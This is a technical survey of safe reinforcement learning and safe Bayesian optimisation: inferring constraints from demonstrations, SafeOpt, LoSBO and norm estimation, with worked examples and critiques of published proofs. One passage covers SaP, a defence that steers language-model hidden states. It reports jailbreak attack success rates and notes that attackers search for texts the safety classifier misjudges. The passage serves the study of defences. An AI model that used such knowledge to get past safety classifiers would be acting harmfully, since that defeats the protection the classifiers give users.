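The published requirement is more than d·ln(mk/δ)/(2ε²(1 − γ)) runs from each demonstrator. The proof in the appendix contains a slip, however. It uses McDiarmid's inequality, which involves the square of the largest change that a single run can make to the average, but it leaves out the square. A run's total cost is at most 1/(1 − γ), because each step costs at most 1. With the square restored, the proof works if the number of runs from each demonstrator exceeds

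ln(mk/δ)/(2ε²(1 − γ)²).

The corrected expression no longer contains the number of features, d, but the factor (1 − γ) is now squared. The published number is still large enough whenever d ≥ 1/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.9 the error matters only with fewer than ten features.

Suppose there are four features, four constraints and 200 demonstrators, with γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. The published formula requires about 19,400 runs from each demonstrator, and the corrected one about 48,400. The tolerance ε is 1% of the largest possible total cost, which is 10, so a limit on collisions of 5% of steps would in effect become 6%.

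To remove the tolerance, the learner can use a smaller set, the *guaranteed hull*. The learner puts a confidence region around each estimated corner and keeps only the points that lie in the hull for every possible position of the true corners within those regions. If each coordinate in the factory example is uncertain by ±0.05, the guaranteed hull is the triangle x ≥ 0.25, y ≥ 0.25, x + y ≤ 0.7. This triangle has a quarter of the original area and contains none of the three estimated demonstrations. The guaranteed hull is empty if the uncertainty exceeds ±0.1.

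Lindner and colleagues note that the guaranteed hull takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, and that it may be too conservative when there are only a few runs of each policy. Recorded human driving may well contain so few, since a driver rarely repeats a trip thousands of times in the same way.

An inferred safe set needs many demonstrations to be useful, though not to be safe. Theorem 3 bounds the number needed to make a loss of reward unlikely, assuming that the demonstrators are exactly optimal and all rewards are linear in the features. For a true safe set with ten corners, about 1,060 demonstrations bring the probability of any loss below 5%.

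### The experiments

Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with two other approaches. The first, *inverse reinforcement learning*, infers a reward function that explains the demonstrations and then optimises it. They adapted this method in three ways, each with a different assumption about which part of the reward the demonstrators share. The second is an idealised form of imitation, which stores the demonstrators' exact policies and picks whichever scores best on the new task.

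They prove that inverse reinforcement learning can be unsafe even when it explains the demonstrations perfectly. Suppose there are two actions, and the constraints allow each at most half of the time. The only safe policy is to choose each with probability one half. A reward function that makes this policy optimal must give both actions equal reward, but then always taking the first action is also optimal, and that violates a constraint.

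The first experiments used 10 × 10 gridworlds, in which an agent moves between cells, earns rewards at 20 goal cells, and must avoid visiting 10 others too often. The second set used a driving simulator with a four-way intersection. Its constraints allowed speeding in under 20% of steps, driving too close in under 20%, leaving the road in under 10%, and collisions in under 5%. The researchers tested three settings in both environments.

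| Setting | Change in the gridworld | Change in driving | Idealised imitation compared with CoCoRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | none | none | identical in the gridworld, better in driving |
| New task | new goal cells | from turning left or right to going straight | identical in the gridworld, much worse in driving |
| New environment | actions no longer misfire at random | other drivers become aggressive instead of defensive | unsafe in both |

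Across 100 seeds in the gridworlds and five in the driving simulator, CoCoRL consistently returned safe policies, while inverse reinforcement learning often returned unsafe ones. With the inferred rewards, cars usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits or drove too close to others.

In the first two gridworld settings, CoCoRL did no better than picking the best demonstration, so these runs do little to test the claim that the rest of the hull is safe. In the third, more informative setting, the imitated policies became unsafe because the same actions now led to different feature expectations. CoCoRL instead carries over the limits on feature expectations and looks for a new policy that meets them. The hull is still safe as long as the costs, limits and features stay the same.

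The driving experiment tests the interior more directly, because the rewards depend on the car's destination, speed and heading, whereas the hull uses only the four features in the constraints. But the optimiser sometimes failed to find any policy in the hull, especially when the hull was small. The system then fell back on a controller that stands still before the intersection and earns no reward. With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL achieved high rewards. Runs that end in the fallback count as safe, so the low violation figures partly reflect cars that never entered the intersection. Theorem 1 does not cover the fallback unless standing still lies in the hull.

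Lindner and colleagues also state that they "empirically confirm" that every solution found in the hull was truly safe. Theorem 1 would have guaranteed this if the driving program had met all its conditions. But the theorem assumes exact feature expectations, whereas the optimiser uses simulated trips to estimate whether a new policy is in the hull. The check is evidence that estimation and numerical errors caused no violation in the solutions found.

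The driving simulation can't show that real driving constraints are linear in the four chosen features, because the researchers wrote the simulator's constraints in terms of these features and then gave the same features to CoCoRL. The theorem covers untested rewards and demonstrations, but only where its conditions hold.

### Learning from what demonstrators avoid

CoCoRL's safety proof uses only the fact that the demonstrations are safe. If the demonstrators are also good at their tasks, the behaviour they avoid gives further information about the constraints. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, assume that the demonstrator minimises a known objective, such as path length. If the demonstrated path takes a detour, every shorter path must then break some constraint.

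Their method samples shorter paths and looks for unsafe regions that contain no state from a demonstration and at least one state from every shorter path. Usually many regions fit, and the method counts a state as safe only if it lies outside all of them, as Sridharan and Yoo's learner does. The result is a hard constraint on individual states, whereas CoCoRL limits averages. The safe set need not be convex.

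The user must specify the form of the unsafe region in advance, for example one rectangular box of unknown size and position. If this *parameterisation* is exactly right, the true region is among those that fit the demonstrations, so every state counted as safe lies outside it, and containment holds.

The guarantee is lost if the parameterisation is too simple. Suppose there are two obstacles, but the demonstrators only had to go around the first, and one of them passed between the two. A single box explains all the data, but no single box can cover both obstacles without covering the path between them. The method adds boxes only when the current number can't explain the data, so it keeps one box and certifies the ground under the second obstacle as safe. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of data can guarantee an upper limit on the number of boxes needed, because the demonstrations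 may never touch part of the constraint.

Allowing more boxes than necessary preserves the guarantee but can shrink the safe set drastically. If boxes can be arbitrarily small, an extra box could cover any state that no demonstration visited, so the method can certify only the states that the demonstrations visited.

A later method, presented in Chou, Ozay and Berenson's *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020), requires only that no small change would improve a demonstration, and it allows the cost function to be partly unknown. Containment still requires the exact parameterisation. The results also depend heavily on what is assumed about the cost function. In one example, a cost function with two unknown weights allowed for the possibility that the demonstrator wanted the longest path, so the method could not certify anything as safe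 or unsafe. With 20 unknown weights that all penalised length, the method recovered the constraint exactly.

Human demonstrations are rarely even locally optimal. The method has a relaxed version for this case, but Chou and colleagues say that containment is then difficult to guarantee. The sets they recovered still tended to be conservative in practice. With five human demonstrations of a robot bartender, the relaxed version recovered the true safe and unsafe sets. Their containment theorem doesn't cover this result, and they could check it only because they knew the true constraints.

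Even where the theorem applies, the certified set may be too small to plan in. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, say that satisfying every constraint consistent with the data is impossible in most realistic settings, such as a robot arm in a cluttered home. They instead put a probability distribution over the possible constraints and plan paths that are safe with a chosen probability. This lets the robot enter regions that might be unsafe, and the stated probability depends on the prior.

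### From driving to language models

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025), which shares two authors with CoCoRL, applies CoCoRL's geometry to text. It introduces SaP (Safety Polytope), which works on a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model. SaP learns flat boundaries that separate the hidden states of safe texts from those of unsafe ones. If the hidden state crosses a boundary while the model is writing, SaP moves it back with the smallest change it can find.

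In tests against nine methods for getting models to produce harmful text, SaP reduced the average attack success rate from 12.92% to 0.26% on Llama2-7B, from 55.77% to 3.25% on Ministral-8B, and from 27.57% to 11.81% on Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on a standard knowledge test barely changed, but Ministral-8B often produced incoherent text under attack.

CoCoRL's guarantee does not hold for SaP. Computing a convex hull is impractical with thousands of dimensions, so SaP trains a classifier on examples labelled safe or unsafe. The classifier's boundaries lie between the two groups, so the set they enclose can include points outside the convex hull of the safe examples. The classifier also makes mistakes, with test accuracies between 84% and 91% on the three models. Finally, SaP only approximately solves the problem of moving a hidden state back into the estimated set, so the state may remain outside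 it.

A convex hull of safe hidden states wouldn't restore the proof. CoCoRL's points are averages over many runs, so the midpoint between two of them describes a coin toss between two policies. A hidden state represents a single text, and the midpoint between two hidden states may correspond to a quite different text. The coin-toss argument doesn't show that this text is safe. CoCoRL derives the convexity of the safe region from linear costs, but here convexity is an extra assumption.

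Some evidence supports using flat boundaries for this problem. The boundaries learned in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) converged to two planes, which the paper treats as suggestive evidence that a simple linear description works in its setting.

Chen and colleagues say that their work lacks a rigorous theory. They derive a bound on how many examples it takes to learn such a region to a given accuracy, but it assumes that flat boundaries can separate the safe and unsafe examples perfectly and that training finds a solution. Even if both assumptions hold, the bound limits only the average error on texts from the same distribution as the training examples. An attacker searches for the texts that the classifier gets wrong, just as an optimiser finds the unsafe options in an estimated safe set.

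## Safe sets built from confidence bounds

CoCoRL's safe set grows only when somebody supplies a new safe demonstration. SafeOpt, an algorithm by Sui and colleagues, can enlarge its set by itself because each trial can certify new options as safe.

Its safety proof first uses a statistical theorem to show that, with high probability, an error band contains the unknown function at every option and after every trial. A short induction then shows that every trial is safe.

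### Gaussian process regression

The original SafeOpt uses one function f as both objective and constraint. For the cart, f(x) is the safety margin at gain x, which is the clearance minus the required 10 cm, measured in decimetres. A clearance of 30 cm therefore gives a margin of 2. The threshold h is 0, and the engineer is looking for the gain with the largest margin.

A Gaussian process treats the unknown values of f as random variables with a joint normal distribution. Before any trial, each value has mean 0, and the kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two gains. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

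k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/(2l²)),

where l is the *length scale*. With l = 2, the correlation is 0.88 between gains one unit apart, 0.61 at two units and 0.14 at four. A good result at −6 therefore raises the prediction at −5 a lot and the prediction at −2 only slightly.

After t trials, the distribution at each gain is still normal, with mean and variance

μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ(Kₜ + λI)⁻¹y,

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ(Kₜ + λI)⁻¹kₜ(x).

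Here y is the vector of measurements, Kₜ is the matrix of kernel values between the tried gains, kₜ(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and the tried gains, λ is the assumed noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. The variance depends on which gains were tried but not on the measurements.

Suppose the engineer runs one trial at −6, measures a margin of 2.0, and assumes the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, so λ = 0.04. The prediction is then 1.92 with σ = 0.20 at −6, 1.70 with σ = 0.50 at −5, and 1.17 with σ = 0.80 at −4.

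### The RKHS norm

The cart's margin function is fixed, not random. In *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) stress that they use the Gaussian process only to help design the algorithm, not as an assumption about how f arose. The analysis therefore needs another assumption to limit what f can be, and it uses a bound on f's RKHS norm.

The kernel's *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS) consists of weighted sums of bumps shaped like the kernel, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢk(x, zᵢ), together with the limits of such sums. The norm of a sum is given by

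‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ).

A single bump of height 2 has norm 2. A sharp change needs large bumps of opposite sign close together, which make the norm large. If f equals 2 at gain −6, its norm is at least 2.5 if it falls to 0 at −4, at least 4.2 if it does so at −5, and at least 8.1 if at −5.5. An upper bound B on the norm therefore rules out the kind of narrow dip at −5.5 that the engineer's data alone could not exclude.

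A norm bound also implies a Lipschitz constant, which for this kernel is B/l. With B = 3 and l = 2, the margin can change by at most 1.5 decimetres, or 15 cm, per unit of gain. The engineer's figure of 8 cm is stricter, so she needs a separate reason to believe it.

### How wide the error band must be

SafeOpt needs a multiplier βₜ large enough that the band μₜ(x) ± βₜσₜ(x) contains f(x) for all x and all t at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. A theorem of Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, gives, after rearrangement,

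βₜ = B + (R/√λ)·√(ln det(I + Kₜ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

The noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The theorem is essentially a result from Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis that researchers in the field had largely overlooked.

In βₜ, the term B covers the error that comes from not knowing f between the tried gains. This error could make the prediction at x wrong by up to ‖f‖σₜ(x) even if the measurements were exact. The other term covers the measurement noise and contains the log-determinant, which is twice the *information gain*, a measure of how much the trials reveal about f under the Gaussian process model.

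The band can hold at infinitely many gains without a union bound because the proof summarises all the noise so far in a single number. The noise changes the prediction at any x by at most that number times σₜ(x)/√λ, so bounding the number bounds the effect at every x. Whitehouse and colleagues use Ville's inequality to bound the number at all times, as Saligrama does for the braking controller.

In the example, B = 3, R = 0.2 and δ = 0.05. After one trial the determinant is 1 + 1/0.04 = 26, so β = 3 + √(3.26 + 5.99) = 6.04. The table compares the resulting lower bounds with those for β = 2, a common rule of thumb.

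| Gain | Mean | σ | Lower bound, β = 2 | Lower bound, β = 6.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1.92 | 0.20 | 1.53 | 0.74 |
| −5 | 1.70 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −1.33 |
| −4 | 1.17 | 0.80 | −0.44 | −3.69 |

Earlier theorems gave wider bands. The original SafeOpt analysis used the multiplier √(2B² + 300γₜ ln³(t/δ)), where γₜ is the largest information gain possible from t trials. In the example, the multiplier exceeds 150. Just after a successful trial at −6, the lower bound there would be about −29, nearly three metres below the threshold.

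Chowdhury and Gopalan reduced the multiplier to B + R√(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ))), for a λ slightly above 1. Vignola and colleagues use a version of this bound for each coordinate of a robot's unknown dynamics. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, then replaced the worst-case γ with a determinant computed from the actual trials. They report that the rigorous bounds had been too wide to be useful, so practitioners had often used heuristics instead and lost the guarantee.

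### The algorithm

SafeOpt takes as input a finite list of options, a seed set S₀ of safe options, the threshold h, a Lipschitz constant L and the quantities needed to compute β. It then repeats four steps.

1. **Bounds.** For each option, compute the interval μ ± βσ and intersect it with all earlier intervals for that option. Call the ends of the result ℓₜ(x) and uₜ(x). For seeds, the first interval is everything from h upwards.
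2. **Expansion.** Add to the safe set every option x′ for which some x already in the set satisfies ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.
3. **Choice.** Find the members of the set that could be the best option, because their upper bound is at least as high as every lower bound in the set. Find also the members that could expand the set, because some outside option would qualify if their true value were as high as their upper bound. Among all of these, pick the one with the widest interval.
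4. **Update.** Try that option, measure the result and refit the Gaussian process.

After the engineer's first trial, the lower bound at −6 is 0.74. With L = 0.8 decimetres per unit of gain, the safe set extends 0.74/0.8 = 0.92 units on each side of −6, from about −6.9 to −5.1. If she ran ten trials at −6 and they averaged 2.0, the lower bound would rise to 1.59 and the set would run from about −8 to −4, the same set she computed at the start of her search from an assumed lower bound of 26 cm on the clearance. SafeOpt would not run all ten trials there, because its choice rule favours options with wide intervals.

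### Why every trial is safe

If the error bands contain f at every option after every trial, then every option in every safe set Sₜ is truly safe, by induction on t.

The seeds in S₀ are safe by assumption. Now suppose that all of Sₜ₋₁ is safe, and let x′ be an option that SafeOpt adds at step t because of some x in Sₜ₋₁. Then

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The first inequality is the Lipschitz condition, the second holds because the bands contain f, and the third is the rule for admitting x′. So all of Sₜ is safe too. SafeOpt tries only members of its safe set, so the whole run contains no violation if the bands contain f throughout, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ.

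Sui and colleagues also describe a variant that admits x′ if its own lower bound is at least h. The proof is even shorter, since f(x′) ≥ ℓₜ(x′) ≥ h, and needs no Lipschitz constant. This variant became popular in robotics after *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) introduced it for tuning flying robots.

The proof requires the confidence bands to hold at all times because SafeOpt never removes a gain it has certified as safe. It intersects each new interval with the earlier ones, so a lower bound can rise but never fall. If a band is wrong even once and SafeOpt certifies an unsafe gain as a result, that gain stays in the safe set for the rest of the run.

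The probability δ is taken only over the measurement noise. If the engineer repeated the whole tuning run many times on the same cart, with fresh noise each time, at most about 5% of the runs would contain a violation. This bound holds for every margin function that satisfies the assumptions, whereas the Bayesian probability of Gelbart and colleagues is an average over functions.

But δ doesn't include doubt about the assumptions. If the engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that the true norm exceeds B, her overall probability of a violation could be as high as 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24%.

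### Which assumptions a user can check

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it | Can a user check it? |
|---|---|---|
| All seeds are safe | start of the induction | usually, from experience or simulation |
| f lies in the kernel's RKHS | error band | only in part |
| The norm of f is at most B | error band | no |
| The noise is within R | error band | partly, by repeating safe trials |
| L is large enough | expansion of the set | sometimes, from physics or simulation |

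Sui and colleagues are inconsistent about the seeds. Their problem statement requires a seed set with at least one safe option, but their theorem assumes that all the seeds are safe. The engineer should follow the theorem's assumption, because SafeOpt treats every seed as certified and may try any of them.

Sui and colleagues note that for a finite list of options, the RKHS assumption holds automatically with many common kernels. If the engineer considers only 81 gains, every possible margin function lies in the RKHS, and only the size of its norm matters. Fiedler and colleagues point out that on a continuous range, a wrong length scale can put f outside the space. They add that in practice users often re-estimate the length scale during the run, whereas the analysis assumes a fixed kernel.

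Trials can show that B is too small but not that it is large enough. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) explains that, among all functions that pass through the measured values, one has the smallest norm, which can be computed. The true norm is at least that large, but it could be far larger if f has a dip between the tried gains. The paper estimates the norm from how fast the approximation error shrinks as data accumulate. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* concludes that engineers cannot at present derive a reliable upper bound on the norm from what they usually know about a machine. It therefore proposes LoSBO, whose safety depends only on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise.

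An engineer can partly check SafeOpt's confidence intervals by comparing them with each other. If two intervals for the same gain do not overlap, at least one of them must be wrong, and the engineer should stop. Overlap does not show that the intervals are correct, since all of them may miss the true value.

She can estimate the noise by repeating a trial at a safe gain and looking at the scatter, but R must also hold at gains she hasn't tried. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows any noise model that a computer can sample from, but still assumes that the norm is known.

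Estimating L from trials is circular when the constraint is hard, because, as Fiedler and colleagues observe, those trials would already have to be safe. If L is too small, the induction fails even when every error band is correct. This happened with the engineer's set, which ran from −8 to −4 although the safe gains began at −7.5.

### How valid bounds can stop exploration

Suppose the model predicts a margin of 1.0 at an untried gain, with σ = 0.2. With β = 2, the lower bound is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the variant without a Lipschitz constant admits the gain. With β = 10, the lower bound is 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.0, so the gain is excluded. If the theorem requires β = 10, the engineer has no proof that the gain is safe, even though it probably is.

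More trials don't always help. Suppose she considers only whole-number gains, starts at −6 and uses the variant without a Lipschitz constant. However many times she repeats the trial at −6, σ at −5 never falls below 0.47, because measuring one gain perfectly still leaves its neighbour uncertain. If the results average 2.0, the prediction at −5 approaches 1.76, and with β at least 6.04 the lower bound there stays below −1. The same is true at −7 by symmetry, so she never leaves −6, whereas with β = 2 she could have left after one trial.

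A finer grid would let her take smaller steps, and a Lipschitz constant would also help. With L = 0.8, two trials at −6 averaging 2.0 give a lower bound of 1.10 there, which is enough to certify both neighbours as safe.

Choosing a very large B for safety makes the problem worse, because β is always larger than B. With B = 50, she would need 29 trials at −6, averaging 2.0, before the lower bound even at that point rose above zero. Fiedler and colleagues warn that an overly cautious norm bound can leave the algorithm stuck. They add that users can hardly judge which bounds are cautious, because existing theory gives good intuitions about the norm but no numerical bounds.

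### Reaching the best option

A run that stays at −6 forever satisfies the safety theorem. Sui and colleagues separately prove that SafeOpt finds a nearly optimal option, where "optimal" means the best option it can reach safely.

The definition of the *reachable set* assumes that the algorithm can learn f at certified options to within an error ε. The algorithm can then certify any x′ for which f(x) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h at some certified x. Repeating this step from the seeds until nothing new qualifies gives the reachable set. If the cart had a second range of safe gains beyond a wide unsafe gap, that range would lie outside the reachable set, even if it contained the best gain.

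Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and, from some trial t* onwards, the option with the highest lower bound is within ε of the best reachable one. Here t* is the first t that satisfies

t/(bₜγₜ) ≥ C(n + 1)/ε²,

where bₜ is the square of the original multiplier, n is the number of options reachable when ε = 0, and C = 8/ln(1 + 1/λ).

Suppose 60 of the engineer's 81 gains are reachable and she wants to come within 1 cm of the best margin. The formula gives more than ten trillion trials, or roughly ten million years at 30 seconds each. Real runs may converge far sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. The safety part of the theorem applies from the first trial.

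An algorithm can have a safety guarantee and still miss the best option, as a comparison by Sui and colleagues shows. They tested SafeOpt against SAFE-UCB, which builds its safe set by the same rule but always tries the member with the highest upper bound. The safety induction applies to both because it doesn't depend on which member the algorithm picks. But SAFE-UCB sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it neglected options just above the threshold that would have let the set expand. SafeOpt tries such options and did better on average.

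*Transductive Active Learning with Application to Safe Bayesian Optimization* strengthens the earlier results on exploration. It proves that a family of methods reduces uncertainty to the smallest level obtainable from the accessible data, including uncertainty about options outside the accessible region. The number of options is also an obstacle, because most current methods rely on dividing the range into a finite grid, as Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2026) note in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*. The cart's controller actually has four gains, so a grid with 81 values for each would have about 43 million points.

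Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt against SAFE-UCB on random functions drawn from a Gaussian process on a grid of 2,500 points, a setting they describe as a perfect match for their prior assumptions. Both algorithms rarely tried an unsafe option. But a function drawn this way on n points has a squared norm of n on average, so these functions had norms of about 50, and a valid multiplier would have had to exceed that. Sui and colleagues don't report the multiplier they used. Fiedler and colleagues infer from the description that it was some form of heuristic, in which case the theorem doesn't cover these runs.

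## When the constants behind a confidence bound are unknown

SafeOpt's safety theorem holds only if the multiplier β is large enough, and computing the required β takes a bound B on the norm of the unknown function. Engineers rarely have this bound, so they have used a fixed β instead. Fiedler and colleagues found β = 2 in the quadrotor work of Berkenkamp and colleagues, and 3 or 4 in later robotics papers. To the knowledge of Fiedler and colleagues, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants relied on such a heuristic.

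The theorem doesn't cover these implementations. After one trial on the cart, the proof required a multiplier of 6.04, so a band with β = 2 is about a third of the required width. The function may still lie inside the narrower band, and Fiedler and colleagues accept that several groups have tuned robots successfully this way.

An engineer can't find a good β by raising it until the crashes stop, because a hard constraint allows no crashes, even during tuning. A β that worked on one machine may also be too small for another whose margin function is more irregular.

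### How often the shortcut fails

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the bands without any optimisation. They generated 100 random functions with norm 10, drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each, and checked whether the band with β = 2 contained the whole function. On average, it failed for 2,727 of the 10,000. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, close to the 4,453 it would be if the band always failed for 27% of the functions and never for the rest. Whether β = 2 is wide enough therefore depends much more on the function than on the noise.

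A band can miss part of the function without causing a violation, for example if it is wrong only where the algorithm never samples. They therefore also ran the optimisation itself, again on 100 functions with norm 10. Each method had a million runs of 20 trials, 10,000 on each function. The threshold was a little below each function's average value, so part of the range was unsafe. Every method received a correct Lipschitz constant, computed from the true function.

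The table compares SafeOpt with β = 2, SafeOpt with the proved multiplier (which they call Real-β-SafeOpt), and their own method, LoSBO, which doesn't use the norm for safety. They ran Real-β-SafeOpt with three values of B and a failure probability δ of 1%. Final performance is how far the recommended option lies above the threshold, as a percentage of the distance from the threshold to the best option.

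| Method | Runs that could not start | Runs with a violation, all functions | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 (doubled) | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
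| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

The average violation rate in the row for B = 2.5 is misleading. Although the norm bound is four times too small, only 0.859% of runs across all functions contained a violation, which is below the permitted 1%. But the theorem's 1% limit applies to each function separately, and on the worst function the rate was 13 times that limit. The engineer has one cart, with one margin function, and she can't tell whether it resembles the worst of the hundred functions.

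With a correct or doubled B there were no violations, as expected from the theorem. However, 30% and 68% of these runs, respectively, could not start, so they were only trivially safe. The table also shows why β = 2 is appealing. Nearly all runs start, the final option is better, and there are no violations on most functions.

These conditions also favour SafeOpt. The researchers generated the functions from the same kernel and length scale that the algorithm used, and there is no such match on a real machine.

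Fiedler and colleagues found that the known formulas for the norm don't help in choosing the right B. One formula expresses the norm as a kind of energy that weights rapid oscillations heavily. To use it, the engineer would need to know how strongly the clearance oscillates at every frequency, including at gains she has never tried.

### Safety from a Lipschitz constant and a noise bound

Fiedler and colleagues therefore removed the norm from the safety argument. LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, assumes that the engineer knows a Lipschitz constant L and a number E that the noise in a measurement never exceeds. After measuring y at option x, it adds to the safe set every option x′ for which

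y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The proof is an induction like SafeOpt's. The starting options are safe by assumption, and for any option x′ that LoSBO adds later,

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The first inequality is the Lipschitz condition, the second is the noise bound, and the third is the rule for adding x′. None of them involves probability, and if both constants are right, a violation is impossible.

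LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process, but only to decide which option in the safe set to try next. The engineer can therefore set β to 2, or change it halfway through the run. A poor choice of β, kernel or length scale makes the search slower, but can't make it unsafe.

Suppose a trial gives a reading of 1.0, with E = 0.1, L = 2 and a threshold of 0. The true value is at least 0.9 and falls by at most 2 per unit of distance, so every option within 0.9/2 = 0.45 units is safe. If L is really 3, the true value at the edge of this certified region could be 0.9 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.45. The correct radius is 0.9/3 = 0.3, and LoSBO cannot detect the mistake before it tries an option more than 0.3 units away.

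Even with correct constants, an option at the edge can look unsafe. If its true value is exactly 0, noise can push the reading down to −0.1, and an operator who sees that might hit the emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling E to avoid such false alarms. In the example, E = 0.2 reduces the radius to 0.4, so the true value at the edge is at least 0.1 and no reading there can fall below 0. They used the doubled value in their experiments, which gave LoSBO some extra margin.

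The noise bound E is as open to doubt as L, because many common noise models have no bound. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the engineer sets E = 0.1, a single reading overstates the true value by more than E with probability 2.3%. Over 30 trials, the chance that at least one reading does so is about 50%. LoSBO never removes an option from its safe set, so one such reading can leave an unsafe option there for the rest of the run. Whether this happens depends on how steeply the function falls near that reading. Raising E to 0.25 would be a worthwhile precaution here, because it lowers the chance per reading to about one in 3.5 million and shrinks the radius only from 0.45 to 0.375.

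LoSBO had the best final performance of the five in the table. It could explore with β = 2, whereas Real-β-SafeOpt needs bands wide enough for the proof. But no theorem shows that LoSBO finds the best reachable option. The proof for SafeOpt doesn't carry over, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly on some functions, although they never came across one.

Its safe set is also a union of balls around the options already tried, so a standard optimiser can search each ball directly and the engineer doesn't need to divide the range into a grid. Fiedler and colleagues call this variant LoS-GP-UCB and tested it on benchmark functions with up to ten dimensions.

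### Is the Lipschitz constant any easier to know?

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) object in *PACSBO* that engineers usually don't know the Lipschitz constant L or the noise bound either, and that estimating L is itself delicate. If they are right, LoSBO replaces one unknown constant with two.

The case for LoSBO is that an engineer can at least interpret its constants. L is the fastest rate at which the clearance can change as she turns up the gain, and she may be able to bound that rate by reasoning about forces and masses. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Nobody can offer comparable advice about an RKHS norm, but even for L the paper leaves practitioners to judge each case.

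Controller tuning can still be a hard case, because performance may change abruptly where a system becomes unstable. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* gives the example of a system whose deviation from its target is multiplied by a number a at every step. The deviation dies away if a = 0.9999 and grows without limit if a = 1.0001. After 100,000 steps, a deviation that started at 1 is 0.00005 in the first case and about 22,000 in the second. The two values of a differ by 0.0002, so a Lipschitz constant that covers the change must be at least 110 million. With a constant that large, a reading of 1.0 would certify almost nothing beyond the tested option.

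LoSBO's proof uses the Lipschitz constant L only between a tested option and the options certified from it, so a steep drop far away doesn't affect the guarantee. A smaller constant would be enough as long as the search stayed in the region where the function changes slowly. But the engineer would have to know where that region ends, and that is roughly what she is trying to find out.

### Estimating the norm from measurements

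Other methods keep SafeOpt's confidence bands and try to estimate the norm from data. Here too, measurements can miss a narrow dip. For example, if the cart's kernel from the last section has length scale 2 and exact measurements give a margin of 2 at gains −6 and −5, the smoothest function through these two points has norm 2.1. Any function that passes through the same points but drops to 0 at −5.5 has a norm of at least 47. To exclude such a function, a method needs either measurements between the two points or an assumption.

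*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* estimates the norm mainly from measurements. The engineer samples the function on a coarse grid, computes the smallest norm that fits the data, and repeats this on finer and finer grids. The smallest norm can only rise as points are added, and it approaches the true norm. The paper proves that for many common kernels, if the function is somewhat smoother than the RKHS requires, the error shrinks at least as fast as a power of the grid spacing. She can therefore estimate the true norm by fitting a curve to the values so far and extrapolating.

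Suppose she halves the spacing twice and the squared norms are 8, 9 and 9.5. The second increase is half the first, so if the increases keep halving, the limit should be 10, which gives a norm of about 3.2. A second algorithm in the paper uses the fitted rate to estimate an upper bound.

Like SafeOpt's theorem, this method applies to one fixed function. But the method's own theorem describes a rate of convergence with an unknown constant, and the engineer has to infer both the rate and the constant from a few grids. A dip narrower than the finest spacing would leave 8, 9 and 9.5 unchanged, and her extrapolation would be far too low. The theory also doesn't yet cover the squared exponential kernel, which the cart example uses.

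The larger obstacle for safe optimisation is that the samples must be noise-free and safe to take. This is realistic when a computer can evaluate the function. In approximate model predictive control, for example, an engineer replaces a slow controller with a fast approximation and can query the slow one offline. But a fine grid over all the cart's gains would include some that wreck it. She could sample a simulator instead, but that would estimate the norm of the simulator's function rather than the real cart's.

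PACSBO works with the few noisy measurements that a safe search provides. Tokmak and colleagues generate thousands of random functions that fit the measurements and vary freely elsewhere. Each is a finite weighted sum of kernel bumps, so a computer can calculate its norm exactly. They then assume that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of such functions. The computer can't average over infinitely many, so it averages over q of them and adds a margin of

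(largest norm − smallest norm)·√(ln(2/δ)/(2q)).

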